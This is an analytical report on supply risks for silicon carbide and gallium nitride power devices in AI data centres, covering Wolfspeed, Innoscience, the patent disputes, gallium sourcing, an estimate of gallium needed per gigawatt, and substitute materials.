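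Wolfspeed's position in late 2026 is better but still weak. Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed's revenue rebounds by 3.6% in September quarter to $155m* reports a quarterly net loss of $111.4 million. The company used $96.5 million in cash during the quarter and had $995.1 million left, enough for about ten more quarters at that rate. Device sales are recovering, but sales of substrates and other materials fell to $38.2 million, less than half their level five quarters earlier.

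AI data centres are Wolfspeed's fastest-growing market. Revenue from them rose 20% in the June quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed's device revenue rebound driven by AI data center business*, then stayed about level in the September quarter. It more than doubled over twelve months. The company still calls the business "moderate", and cars affect the industry's silicon carbide output much more than data centres do.

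More than 70% of the capacity at Wolfspeed's Mohawk Valley factory seems to be unused. Wolfspeed's target is to run the factory at 25 to 30% of capacity, which would be enough to stop losing money on production, but it has not reached that level. In October 2026 the US Department of War announced a conditional 30-year loan of $1.5 billion to the company, and the first $600 million would replace expensive debt. Wolfspeed does not need new sites while so much capacity is idle, and chief executive Robert Feurle says the programme will not pay for any.

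If China restricted substrate exports, Wolfspeed could therefore produce more without building anything, although it would have to hire staff and restart furnaces. Western buyers would lose much of that protection if the company failed again. Low Chinese prices could create a dependence on China that does not exist today, even if no government intended it.

Prices may already be recovering. In July, distributors said that 150-millimetre substrates were in tight supply and that customers had to pay more for extra wafers, according to Huang (2026), in *Six-inch SiC substrate price rebounds as supply tightens*. But distributors benefit when buyers believe supply is tight, and Chen forecast in September that the rebound would come in 2027. In the same month, Huang (2026), in *China's 8-inch SiC suppliers turn to pricing discipline after 6-inch price war*, reported that China's leading firms were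 choosing customers more carefully and protecting their margins on the larger wafers. Higher prices would help Wolfspeed survive.

### Growing gallium nitride on silicon

Large crystals of gallium nitride are even harder to grow than those of silicon carbide, so most makers of gallium nitride power devices grow a thin film of it on silicon wafers instead. They put the wafers in a reactor at roughly 1,000°C and pass ammonia and a vapour containing gallium over them. The gases break apart on the hot surface, where gallium and nitrogen atoms join to form a crystal. This process, called metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD), adds a few micrometres an hour, so a complete film takes hours.

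A gallium nitride film grown directly on silicon would crack, because its atoms are spaced about 17% closer together than silicon's and it shrinks more as it cools. Makers therefore start with buffer layers that contain aluminium. These squeeze the film while it is hot, which offsets the stretching as it cools. A final layer of aluminium gallium nitride draws electrons into a thin sheet just beneath it, which carries the transistor's current.

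With the film in place, the wafer is the same size and shape as any other silicon wafer. A power transistor has much larger features than a modern processor, so a factory does not need the latest equipment to make one. ChinaTalk's *Fixing the GaN Problem*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that old chip factories can process the wafers with tools they have already paid off. But the factories have to keep gallium away from their silicon products, because it changes how silicon conducts.

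Few have the skill to grow the film. ChinaTalk expects this to be the main obstacle if governments needed to convert old factories quickly, and suggests stockpiling coated wafers or speeding up reactor production. So apart from the gallium itself, film growth is the narrowest point in the supply chain. A few firms, led by Aixtron of Germany and Veeco of the United States, make the reactors that grow the film, while the largest producer using such equipment is Chinese.

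### Innoscience's lead

That producer is Innoscience, a Suzhou-based company that designs and manufactures its transistors. It was the first company to mass-produce gallium nitride on 200-millimetre wafers. According to ChinaTalk, it makes nearly four times as many wafers as TSMC, the second-largest producer, and charges nearly 50% less than its competitors. About 97% of its chips work, compared with less than 90% elsewhere. Manufacturers guard yield figures closely, so comparisons between firms are approximate.

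Yield explains little of the price gap, since raising it from 90 to 97% gives only 8% more working chips per wafer. Wafer size matters more. ChinaTalk says moving from 150 to 200-millimetre wafers gives up to 80% more chips at 60 to 70% of the cost. If that is the cost per chip, size and yield together would make Innoscience's chips about 35 to 45% cheaper than those of a rival still using 150-millimetre wafers. That would account for most of the gap, and a rival with larger wafers and good yields could close much of it.

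Innoscience also accepted heavy losses while it learned. In 2021 its gross margin was worse than minus 266%, so it spent over $3.66 on production for every dollar of sales. State-backed funds invested at least $350 million. Innoscience's gross margin has since turned positive, but ChinaTalk does not expect a net profit before 2027.

Innoscience's market share is less clear than its lead in production. Golden took the estimate of nearly 30% of the market for gallium nitride power devices from TrendForce. *The United States Is Repeating Its Silicon Mistake with Gallium Nitride* (Yadav, 2026) gives the same figure without a source. Both may well come from the same estimate, so they do not confirm each other. If the 30% is a share of revenue, and Innoscience sells similar products at half its rivals' prices, it makes about 46% of all gallium nitride power devices. Neither share is a monopoly,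 but 46% would give the company far more influence over buyers' costs.

Some of Innoscience's competitors also depend on it. STMicroelectronics invested $50 million in Innoscience's 2024 share listing, and both STMicroelectronics and the American firm onsemi have gained access to Innoscience's Chinese factories. A data-centre operator could therefore buy a Western-branded chip that was made in China.

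Innoscience is the only Chinese company among NVIDIA's partners for gallium nitride in 800 VDC power systems. That partnership is easy to overrate, because NVIDIA works with several suppliers and had not approved any company's gallium nitride design for this system when ChinaTalk published its essay in the spring of 2026. At that point, all of them were only reference designs. In October 2026, Infineon said it was expanding its own work with NVIDIA (Chen, 2026, *Infineon, Nvidia push gallium nitride power for 800-volt AI data centers*). That work focuses on the intermediate converter.

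### TSMC's exit and the race to larger wafers

TSMC is leaving the gallium nitride business. ChinaTalk attributes this to the higher profits TSMC can earn on AI chips. If so, demand for AI chips is displacing production of gallium nitride devices, which help to power those chips.

TSMC's exit matters most to Navitas and EPC, two American firms that design gallium nitride transistors but own no factories and relied on TSMC to make them. They are moving production to Powerchip in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States. Another Taiwanese manufacturer, Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), has licensed TSMC's technology. According to TrendForce, VIS can make devices for 15 to 1,200 volts, on either silicon wafers or wafers designed to suit gallium nitride better. TSMC's customers therefore do not have to go to China. But the new manufacturers will reduce Innoscience's lead only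 if they produce more than TSMC is withdrawing.

Infineon and Texas Instruments, which have their own factories, pose the more ambitious challenge. Both have run pilot production on 300-millimetre wafers, and Infineon now advertises its "industry-leading 300mm GaN manufacturing". A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so moving to the larger size could in principle help these firms as the previous increase in wafer size helped Innoscience.

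Film growth may offset much of the gain. ChinaTalk reports that reactors can coat several 200-millimetre wafers together, but currently coat 300-millimetre wafers one at a time because the film has to be very even. A reactor holding three of the smaller wafers covers more area per run than one holding a single large wafer. Infineon and Texas Instruments would still save money in the steps after growth. Whether they can match Innoscience's prices depends on reactors that hold several large wafers, and ChinaTalk found no visible progress on those.

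US export controls could help them stay ahead. The United States requires a licence to export MOCVD reactors used for gallium nitride to China (entry 3B001.a.2 of its export control list). The European Union's list has a matching entry, which applies to Aixtron because it is German. ChinaTalk argues that Innoscience will have to wait for a Chinese toolmaker such as AMEC to develop a 300-millimetre reactor, and says there is no sign that AMEC is close.

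That advantage could be temporary. AMEC already has experience with gallium nitride because it sells reactors for making LEDs from it. At best the controls delay Innoscience's next step, and they are unlikely to shrink its present business, which runs on 200-millimetre wafers and already has the equipment for them.

### What the US patent cases decided

Two of Innoscience's competitors have tried to keep it out of the American market through the U.S. International Trade Commission, which can ban imports that infringe U.S. patents. Both won bans, but neither ban has kept out Innoscience's current products.

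EPC filed its complaint against Innoscience in May 2023. It withdrew two of its four patents from the case, and the Commission found that Innoscience did not infringe a third. The case ended with an import ban based on the fourth. The US patent office later held every claim of that patent invalid, and in February 2026 the customs service ruled that the ban does not cover Innoscience's redesigned products. This account comes from Finnegan (2026), the law firm that represents Innoscience. At that time the ban formally remained in force, and both sides' appeals were continuing.

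The U.S. International Trade Commission issued its final decision in Infineon's case against Innoscience on 7 May 2026. Its *Notice of the Commission's Final Determination Finding a Violation of Section 337* (2026) states that Innoscience infringed two claims of one patent and that four other claims were invalid. The Commission banned imports of the infringing products and ordered Innoscience to stop selling them in the United States. Semiconductor Today's *US ITC's final determination on Infineon vs Innoscience upheld after review* reports that the ban survived a 60-day presidential review. The patent expires in January 2036, according to the Commission's *Semiconductor Devices and Products Containing the Same*.

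Infineon and Innoscience both declared victory. Infineon stressed the ban, while Finnegan (2026) called it "commercially irrelevant" because it affects only discontinued products. An independent report, *ITC Bars Import Of Innoscience Chips Made Before Redesign* (Weld, 2026), supports Innoscience on the main practical point, describing a ban on chips that the company made before an approved redesign.

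The ban would have limited effect on data centres even if it covered current chips. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Limited Exclusion Order* applies to chips, wafers, modules and demonstration boards that Innoscience or its affiliates make or import. It does not list complete power supplies, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could probably still put Innoscience chips in a server power supply and ship it to the United States.

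The dispute continues in Germany, where a Munich court found between August 2025 and July 2026 that Innoscience had infringed three patents and a utility model, a simpler form of protection, and banned the infringing products from the country, according to Semiconductor Today. Before the July ruling, Innoscience said the June rulings affected only discontinued 650 to 700 volt transistors, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Innoscience*.

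China's Supreme People's Court rejected a request to reconsider an earlier decision in Innoscience's favour. Innoscience says Infineon products will now be banned in China, which Infineon disputes (Liu, 2026, *Infineon counters Innoscience claim after China GaN patent setback*). People familiar with the dispute told Liu that the rulings are pushing the two companies into separate territories (2026, *Infineon and InnoScience's GaN patent fight hardens market split*). But Compound Semiconductor's *GaN*, which draws on a talk by the patent lawyer David Radulescu, reports that after four years of lawsuits the companies have changed their designs without agreeing to license each other's patents.

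### Is gallium nitride heading for a Chinese monopoly?

ChinaTalk warns that the market is moving from Innoscience's dominance towards monopoly. It argues that low prices bring Innoscience more customers, whose orders fill its factories and lower its costs again. Rivals without factories run out of places to make their chips, and those that use Innoscience's factories eventually lose access because they compete with it. Solar panels followed a similar path, with Chinese firms driving out Western ones that had once led the market.

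Several facts make a monopoly less likely in the next few years. Innoscience has less than a third of the market by the usual estimate, and the customers that TSMC is leaving have found other manufacturers in Taiwan and the United States. Infineon and Texas Instruments earn money from many other kinds of chip, so they can survive low gallium nitride prices better than a specialist. Old chip factories can also enter the business if someone supplies coated wafers, so one firm would find it hard to keep prices high after its rivals had left.

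Data centres are also a better market for Western suppliers than phone chargers are. Data-centre power systems need controllers, sensors and drivers that work closely with the transistors, and Texas Instruments and Infineon can sell the whole set. ChinaTalk recommends building on this strength, but admits that the largest data-centre companies employ their own engineers, who can combine the cheapest suitable parts from different suppliers.

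The argument that no monopoly will form has a serious gap, because new capacity may not lead to much output. Infineon and Texas Instruments have shown that they can process 300-millimetre wafers, but not how many they make or what each chip costs. Wolfspeed could use part of its government loan to make gallium nitride devices in the United States, but that plan is at an early stage. If these projects stay small, Innoscience could dominate on price alone. On present evidence, it is more likely that Innoscience will be the cheapest and largest supplier but data-centre builders will be able to buy elsewhere for more money.

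For now, losing Innoscience would probably make gallium nitride devices more expensive and delay buyers while they approved other parts. Losing China's gallium would affect other manufacturers too, because reactors in Austria and Texas need the metal as much as those in Suzhou do.

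## Trace gallium to its source and calculate how much is needed

Nearly all gallium comes from alumina refineries, the plants that turn bauxite ore into the raw material for aluminium. AI data centres need very little gallium. The GaN transistors for a gigawatt of AI computing probably take about 11 kilograms, including waste, while the world produces roughly 900 tonnes a year. China could hurt power converter makers by refusing to sell them gallium, but these companies' demand is far too small to cause a shortage.

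### From bauxite to purified metal

Hardly any ore is rich enough to mine for gallium alone. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne on average, according to *Gallium*, Schnebele's February 2026 data sheet for the US Geological Survey (USGS). Zinc ores can contain similar amounts.

An alumina refinery concentrates gallium as a side effect of making alumina. It treats crushed bauxite with hot caustic soda, which dissolves the aluminium and leaves iron and other waste behind as "red mud". Gallium is directly below aluminium in the periodic table and behaves much like it, so much of the gallium dissolves too. When the refinery cools this liquor, aluminium hydroxide crystallises and most of the dissolved gallium stays in the liquid. The refinery then reuses the liquor on fresh ore, and over many rounds the gallium builds up to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 grams per litre.

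To recover gallium, operators send some of the refinery's liquor through columns of resin beads that bind gallium more strongly than aluminium. The liquor then goes back to the refinery. A second solution washes the gallium off the beads, and electrolysis turns it into metal. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so operators can drain it from a warm cell as a liquid. At a concentration of 0.2 grams of gallium per litre, recovering one kilogram takes at least 5,000 litres of liquor.

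The product is primary gallium, typically about 99.99% pure. Semiconductor makers want at least 99.9999%, which means removing 99% of the remaining impurities. Refiners wash the metal with acid and may electrolyse it again. They also freeze it slowly, because a growing crystal pushes most impurities into the liquid around it. They then pour off the liquid, melt the crystal and repeat.

For GaN transistors, a chemical company then converts the purified metal into trimethylgallium, which supplies gallium vapour to the epitaxy reactor. A country with a stockpile of primary gallium therefore still needs a refiner and a chemical plant before it can use the metal in these transistors.

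### Why higher prices bring out little extra gallium

Refineries process bauxite to make alumina, and gallium is a by-product. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs) puts China's 2022 aluminium output at 40.2 million tonnes, which would sell for about $100 billion at an assumed $2,500 a tonne. A year's world output of gallium would sell for about $520 million at the average US import price for 2025. No owner would process more bauxite to add half a percent to revenue. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses gallium as an example of a by-product whose supply responds less to prices and demand.

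Ore is not the immediate limit on gallium supply. Making a tonne of aluminium takes at least four tonnes of bauxite, so the ore for China's 2022 aluminium contained about 8,000 tonnes of gallium, almost nine times what the world now recovers. Most of the gallium leaves with the waste or stays in the refining process because few refineries outside China have recovery columns.

Adding the columns is a risky investment because the owner has to modify a much more valuable process, then sell into a market where one large plant can supply a tenth of the world's gallium. In AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, the economist Ian Lange of the Colorado School of Mines says of oversupply, "The market is so small it would crash."

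According to Funaiole and colleagues, the Chinese government required aluminium producers to build the capacity to extract gallium, so firms did not have to weigh that risk on their own. China's primary gallium output rose twentyfold in ten years, from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. Its aluminium output took 22 years to grow tenfold, so growth in the aluminium industry can't fully explain the rise in gallium output.

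As a result, supply can respond quickly in China but hardly at all elsewhere. Chinese plants use only about 56% of their gallium capacity, so they could probably raise output within months. The average US import price rose about 30% between 2024 and 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that Japan and Russia produced the same small amounts in both years. Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine have an estimated 100 tonnes of capacity between them but produced nothing. Some of that capacity may no longer exist, since Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013 and Hungary in 2015.

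### Output, prices and US imports

Schnebele gives these figures for primary gallium, here converted from kilograms to tonnes:

| Country | Output in 2024 | Estimated output in 2025 | Capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 839 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Russia | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| World (rounded) | 848 | 900 | 1,700 |

China's 99% share follows from the table. The output figures come from a single commercial data firm, Asian Metal, so they are less reliable than they look. Secondary sources also differ from the USGS. For example, AlCircle puts 2024 world output at 760 tonnes, compared with the USGS figure of 848, probably because it used an older estimate.

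The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. It consumed about 19 tonnes in 2025, around 2% of world output, and the USGS counts it as 100% dependent on imports. US consumers held 3.4 tonnes at the end of the year, enough for about nine weeks at that rate.

Import figures by country understate US dependence on Chinese gallium. From 2021 to 2024, Canada supplied 28% of US gallium metal imports, Japan 22%, China 18% and Germany 16%. But Canada and Germany produce no primary gallium, and Japan produces only 3 tonnes a year. Most of what these three countries sell must be metal they bought and refined, or recovered from factory scrap, and much of it probably came from China originally.

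American firms also import gallium in wafers, including an estimated 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide (GaAs) wafers in 2025. Gallium makes up about 48% of GaAs by weight, so those wafers contained around 53 tonnes of it, more than twice the 25 tonnes imported as metal. The USGS excludes the wafers when it calculates import dependence. If China cut gallium supplies, a wafer maker in a third country could have less to sell to American firms, including those that never buy the metal.

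US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 tonnes to 25, although consumption barely changed and consumers' stocks did not grow. Some of the extra metal may have gone to traders or a government stockpile, or been re-exported. The USGS has no figures for government stocks or exports, so nobody can tell from its data how much gallium the United States could draw on in an emergency.

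The average import price of gallium was $277 a kilogram in 2021 and $580 in 2025. AlCircle reports an average of $1,572 outside China for January 2026. The measures differ because the import price averages a whole year of shipments, many of them probably under older contracts. China's export controls help explain the increase, although its tighter rules on sales to the United States are suspended until 27 January 2027, according to The Northern Miner's *China extends reprieve for U.S. mineral buyers* (2026).

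### Planned plants outside China

Four projects have published a tonnage, and builders have started on two of them.

| Project | Planned output per year | Planned start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa and Sojitz, Wagerup, Western Australia | 100 tonnes | No date in the September 2026 US announcement | Ground broken in August 2026 |
| METLEN, Greece | 50 tonnes | Third quarter of 2027 | Under construction |
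| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | 54 tonnes | By 2030 | Planned |
| Atlantic Alumina, Louisiana | 50 tonnes | Not announced with the tonnage | Planned |

The largest project is at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. Venna (2026), in *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery*, reported the final investment decision in July. Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia* says the plant is expected to provide up to 10% of world supply, which is consistent with its planned output of 100 tonnes. Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa's alumina refinery* reports that the department is buying about $174 million of equity. The Australian and Japanese governments are also partners, and all three governments will share part of the output.

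METLEN has the firmest date, and Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reports that it also has customers. A Japanese chemical company has agreed to take up to 16% of the output, or 8 tonnes a year. That is almost as much as all the primary gallium now produced outside China. METLEN expects to sell the remaining output months before production starts, which suggests that buyers will commit to a more secure source before it exists.

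The two American projects are less certain. Korea Zinc plans to recover gallium from zinc-processing residues. Atlantic Alumina wants to extract it from red mud, as part of a $450 million expansion in which the US government is investing $150 million. Extracting gallium from red mud is harder than from refinery liquor because the operator has to dissolve the gallium again before separating it.

Several smaller projects are still testing the methods. The US Department of Energy has chosen Alcoa for a red-mud pilot in Saline County, one of nine pilots sharing $162 million, according to *Alcoa Chosen for Critical Minerals Project in Saline County* (2026). The Department of War gave another company $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Schnebele also lists announced projects in Canada, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

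The four projects in the table would together produce 254 tonnes a year, about 28% of world output in 2025 and 13 times US consumption. Wagerup and METLEN account for 150 tonnes of that, so even if both American projects fail, primary supply outside China would grow from 9 tonnes a year to about 159.

The new plants may not be able to stay open. AlCircle cites a forecast by the Finnish consultancy Rovjok that demand will grow 24% by 2030, or about 216 tonnes measured from 2025 output. The new plants could meet all of that growth, but so could China's 700 tonnes of unused capacity. Gallium also costs over 20% more to produce in the United States than in China. If China floods the market again, the new producers will need long-term contracts or government support to survive.

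Alcoa's chief executive, William Oplinger, says the company could add gallium recovery at other refineries if demand and prices justified it. Supply outside China can therefore grow, but this takes years and requires a buyer to commit to purchases.

### How much gallium a gigawatt needs

A bottom-up estimate starts with the thin film of GaN on a silicon wafer. Gallium nitride has a density of about 6.15 grams per cubic centimetre and is 83% gallium by weight, so each cubic millimetre contains about 5.1 milligrams of gallium. A 200-millimetre wafer has an area of about 31,400 square millimetres. With a film 5 micrometres thick, it holds

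$$31{,}400 \times 0.005 \times 5.1 \approx 800 \text{ milligrams},$$

or 0.8 grams. This is slightly too high for most wafers because aluminium replaces some of the gallium in the buffer layers.

The amount for a data centre depends on how much GaN its converters use and how much material manufacturers waste. In milligrams per kilowatt, which is the same number as kilograms per gigawatt, the requirement is

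$$m = \frac{a\,t\,c}{y\,u},$$

where $a$ is the area of GaN chips per kilowatt in square millimetres, $t$ is the film's thickness in millimetres and $c$ is the 5.1 milligrams of gallium per cubic millimetre. The losses are in the denominator: $y$ is the share of the wafer's area that ends up in working chips, and $u$ is the share of the gallium fed to the reactor that ends up in the film.

If converters use 50 square millimetres of GaN per kilowatt and nothing is wasted, one gigawatt needs about 1,600 wafers and 1.3 kilograms of gallium.

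A real design gives a better figure for the area. EPC, an American designer of GaN transistors, has published a reference design for a converter that lowers 800 volts to 12.5 volts for AI servers. EPC's blog, *GaN Talk*, describes eight modules of about 750 watts each, for a total of 6 kilowatts. EPC's parts list includes 16 transistors in packages of 3 by 5 millimetres and 32 in packages of 2.6 by 3.3 millimetres. Together the packages cover about 515 square millimetres, or 86 per kilowatt. The chips must be smaller than their packages, so 86 is an upper limit for this converter.

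It covers only part of the power path, though. The rectifiers that produce 800 volts in NVIDIA's power racks use SiC, and most regulators beside the processor use silicon, but other designs could use GaN in both places. The table includes a case with 400 square millimetres per kilowatt to allow for GaN at every stage and for spare converters. The loss rates are assumptions, and those in the last row are deliberately pessimistic.

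| Case | GaN area per kilowatt | Wafer area in working chips | Gallium that reaches the film | 200 mm wafers per gigawatt | Gallium per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example, no waste | 50 mm² | 100% | 100% | 1,600 | 1.3 kg |
| EPC design, no waste | 86 mm² | 100% | 100% | 2,700 | 2.2 kg |
| EPC design, with losses | 86 mm² | 80% | 25% | 3,400 | 11 kg |
| High use and heavy losses | 400 mm² | 50% | 10% | 25,500 | 205 kg |

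The third row, 11 kilograms of gallium per gigawatt, is the best single estimate. That much gallium would fit in a two-litre bottle and cost about $17,000 at AlCircle's January price. If developers added 50 gigawatts of AI computing in a year, they would need about 550 kilograms, or 0.06% of world output. In the worst case they would need about 10 tonnes, or 1.1%.

Navitas, the other American designer that relied on TSMC, says in its annual report for 2025 that each of its GaN power chips contains about 95 micrograms of gallium. This separate figure supports the geometry, because with a film 5 micrometres thick it implies a chip of about 3.7 square millimetres, a believable size for such a device.

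Navitas is right that it needs very little gallium, but that doesn't make the supply secure. In the same passage, Navitas tells investors that gallium comes from diverse regions and is not classified as a critical material. The USGS output figures contradict the first claim, and Funaiole and colleagues note that every USGS list of critical minerals since 2018 has included gallium.

Wafers are a more serious constraint than gallium, so GaN transistors could run short even when gallium is plentiful. At 3,400 wafers per gigawatt, a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month would need about ten days for each gigawatt, or well over a year for 50 gigawatts. In the worst case, one gigawatt would take two and a half months.

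A switch to vertical GaN transistors could raise the estimate a great deal. They need a wafer of solid GaN, perhaps 400 micrometres thick, instead of a film on silicon, which means 80 times as much material for the same area. With the same losses, a gigawatt would take about 880 kilograms of gallium, and 50 gigawatts would take 44 tonnes, or 5% of world output. Vertical transistors may need less area to do the same job, which would reduce these amounts. Few converters use them today.

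### Solid gallium arsenide wafers

USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information* attributes about 79% of US gallium consumption to wafers of gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and gallium phosphide. Most of the rest goes into thin films grown by epitaxy.

A GaAs wafer is gallium arsenide throughout, so it contains far more gallium than a silicon wafer with a GaN film. A GaAs wafer 150 millimetres across and 0.675 millimetres thick weighs about 63 grams and contains about 31 grams of gallium. That is 38 times as much gallium as the GaN film on a 200-millimetre wafer contains, even though the GaAs wafer has only slightly more than half the area.

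Data centres use GaAs lasers to send some data short distances through optical fibres. A laser measuring a quarter of a millimetre on each side contains about 0.1 milligrams of gallium, roughly the same as a Navitas power chip. Fifty lasers per kilowatt would contain about 5 kilograms of gallium per gigawatt. If manufacturers lost nine-tenths of the gallium during production, they would need about 54 kilograms per gigawatt, although they can recycle much of this waste.

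So lasers may well require more gallium than power converters. Their supply would also need to be protected separately, because a stock of GaN wafers would not help a laser maker.

### The International Energy Agency's 10% estimate

The IEA's published estimate is far higher. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that by 2030 data centre expansion could require gallium equal to as much as 11% of total 2024 demand. The IEA's online summary gives the figure as up to 10% of "today's supply". Both figures could describe the same tonnage if 2024 demand was about a tenth lower than supply. Both are also the top of a range, though news reports could easily present them as forecasts.

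Ten percent of current gallium output is about 90 tonnes. Spread over 50 gigawatts of new computing, that comes to 1.8 grams per kilowatt, about 160 times the best bottom-up estimate and almost nine times the worst case. Each kilowatt would need about 19,000 Navitas chips to contain that much gallium, whereas the EPC converter uses eight transistors per kilowatt.

The number of gigawatts does not explain the difference. With fewer than 50 gigawatts, each gigawatt would have to contain even more gallium. The IEA's wording does not make clear whether the 90 tonnes covers construction in 2030 alone or all the growth up to then. If it covered 200 gigawatts over several years, the amount per gigawatt would still be about 40 times the bottom-up estimate.

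Lasers don't seem to account for the gallium either. The IEA mentions gallium nitride and gallium arsenide (GaAs) in power converters and radio-frequency components. But 1.8 grams of gallium is enough for about 1,000 square millimetres of solid GaAs wafer, which has room for more than 16,000 lasers of the size above. Even if manufacturers wasted nine-tenths of the wafer, they would get over 1,600 lasers for every kilowatt.

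The IEA expects data centres to require 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030. Spread over 50 gigawatts, that is 1.5 kilograms per kilowatt, or about twelve blank 300-millimetre wafers. A processor that draws a kilowatt needs only a small part of one such wafer, so the silicon estimate must include much more than the material in finished processors. It may count losses during manufacturing, or silicon in other materials such as steel and aluminium alloys. If the IEA calculated gallium in a similar way, its estimate would also be far above what the devices contain.

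That is a guess, however. The IEA says a lack of detailed data on data-centre components prevents a precise assessment, and its discussion of minerals gives no gallium content per device or per megawatt, so nobody outside the agency can say where the 90 tonnes would go. The bottom-up figure is better for power converters because anyone can check each step and replace the assumptions. The IEA's figure is best treated as an unexplained upper limit for everything in a data centre.

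### How long a stock would last

If the bottom-up estimate is roughly right, AI data centres will not cause a gallium shortage. The danger is that a converter maker outside China might be denied the few kilograms it needs. Such small quantities make denial harder to enforce, because a year's supply for the whole industry would fit in a van.

They also make stockpiling cheap. Ten tonnes of gallium would cost about $16 million at AlCircle's January price. At 50 gigawatts a year, it would last about 18 years under the best estimate, or just under one year in the worst case. Even one year would probably give firms enough time to rearrange their supplies, and under the best estimate the stock would last beyond the completion of every plant now planned.

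Existing supplies might be enough for a while. The 3.4 tonnes that US consumers held at the end of 2025 would cover about six years of converters at the same pace if nobody else used any, but makers of radar, phones and LEDs would want the metal too. Converter makers could afford to outbid most of them, since even a hundredfold price increase would raise the cost of gallium to only about $1.7 million per gigawatt. A government could still give weapons makers priority.

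The form of the stock matters as much as its size. Primary metal is cheap and keeps indefinitely, but it is useful only with access to a refinery and a trimethylgallium plant. Trimethylgallium is ready for the reactor but catches fire on contact with air, so storing it in bulk is dangerous. Coated wafers, which ChinaTalk suggests stockpiling, need no further refining, trimethylgallium or difficult film growth. Fifty gigawatts would take about 170,000 wafers, but each suits only certain transistors, so a change in converter design could make them useless.

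A stockpile of gallium would not replace finished chips from Innoscience. If China stopped selling those chips, buyers would need other factories with enough spare capacity to make them, and extra gallium would help only once that capacity existed.

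## Test whether something else would do

A builder who cannot get SiC or GaN devices may be able to use other equipment. For each stage that uses these devices, an analyst can name the best replacement and estimate the efficiency it would lose, the extra space it would need and the added cost. The analyst also needs to know how long engineers would take to redesign and certify the equipment, and whether the replacement is available. Even silicon may be hard to get. 郑栩彤 (2026) reports in *数据中心需求“三个月一变”，功率半导体成供配电核心* that Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments all raised power-semiconductor prices in 2026.

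*How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi et al., 2026) gives a baseline from the efficiency curves of commercial converters. At full load, a GaN rectifier delivers 98.5% of the power it receives, a GaN converter to about 50 volts delivers 98%, and the regulators beside the chip deliver 93.6%, so the whole path is 90.35% efficient. The two GaN stages together lose about 3.5% of the power, less than the regulators, which mostly use silicon already. A replacement that raised the losses in both GaN stages by half would lower the efficiency of the whole path by less than two percentage points.

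### Silicon in place of GaN

Three Infineon engineers, Kasper, Abdel-Rahman and Sanchez (2021), made the most direct comparison in *How to Reap the Benefits of Wide-Bandgap Semiconductors in Server Applications*. They modelled the best server power supply that each material allows. In the rectifier, silicon reached 99% efficiency, while SiC and GaN reached about 99.2% at the same power density. In the circuit that then lowers the voltage, SiC or GaN on the high-voltage side gained 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points over silicon, and adding GaN on the low-voltage side gained another 0.2 to 0.3. An all-silicon supply would therefore be about 0.6 to 0.8 points less efficient than the best mixture. These figures are calculated, not measured, but Infineon had a commercial reason to make the gap look large.

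Normal AI work already lowers efficiency by more than that. Joshi and colleagues calculate that a load swinging between 5 kilowatts and about half a kilowatt once a second lowers the path's efficiency by 1.5 percentage points, compared with a steady load of the same average power.

Silicon needs a more complicated control scheme in the modelled rectifier because of the charge stored in each transistor's built-in diode. Designers could return to an older, simpler rectifier circuit, but *Powering the AI era*, an Infineon white paper (Veereddy and Cherkasov, 2026), puts that circuit's peak efficiency 1 to 1.5 percentage points lower. Using silicon in the second circuit too would bring the total efficiency loss to up to about 2 percentage points.

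Replacing gallium nitride (GaN) with silicon would make power converters less efficient, but the extra space they need is the bigger drawback. Silicon switches more slowly, so its converters need bigger coils and transformers. Texas Instruments, which sells GaN devices, reported in 2022 that its devices had helped Delta Electronics raise power density by 80% but efficiency by only 1%.

The space penalty matters because customers specify both size and efficiency. Infineon's *Powering AI PSU solutions* puts the requirement at more than 97.5% efficiency at densities of around 100 watts per cubic inch. Kasper and colleagues' best mixture reached about 98.5% at 40 watts per cubic inch and 98% at just over 80. If silicon's penalty is the same at both densities, an all-silicon supply would reach about 97.8% at the lower density but only 97.3% at the higher one. It would therefore meet the efficiency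 requirement only if it were bulkier.

Some designers choose silicon even when they can get the alternatives. Electronic Design's *Scaling AI Data Center Power Delivery with Si, SiC, and GaN* describes an Infineon power supply that uses silicon in its second circuit because silicon gives the best value at that circuit's low switching frequency. Designers can also connect several converters in series so that each handles less voltage. Infineon's *Gallium nitride technology in server and telecom applications* says this arrangement can meet efficiency and density targets but is hard to control.

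### SiC in place of GaN

At the higher voltages in a power supply, SiC performs about as well as GaN. The GaN rectifier in Joshi and colleagues' baseline is 98.5% efficient at full load. Power Systems Design reports that a 2-kilowatt Wolfspeed design with SiC and the same basic circuit reached 98.55%. For the second circuit, Veereddy and Cherkasov report a peak of almost 99% for a 5.5-kilowatt SiC converter, against about 98% for the GaN converter in the baseline. The designs differ too much to prove that SiC is better, but the results don't suggest that it is much less efficient.

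GaN's advantage is switching speed. Veereddy and Cherkasov recommend silicon for switching up to 150,000 times a second, SiC up to 500,000, and GaN above that. Slower switching requires larger inductors and capacitors, so a SiC version would be larger than the fastest GaN designs.

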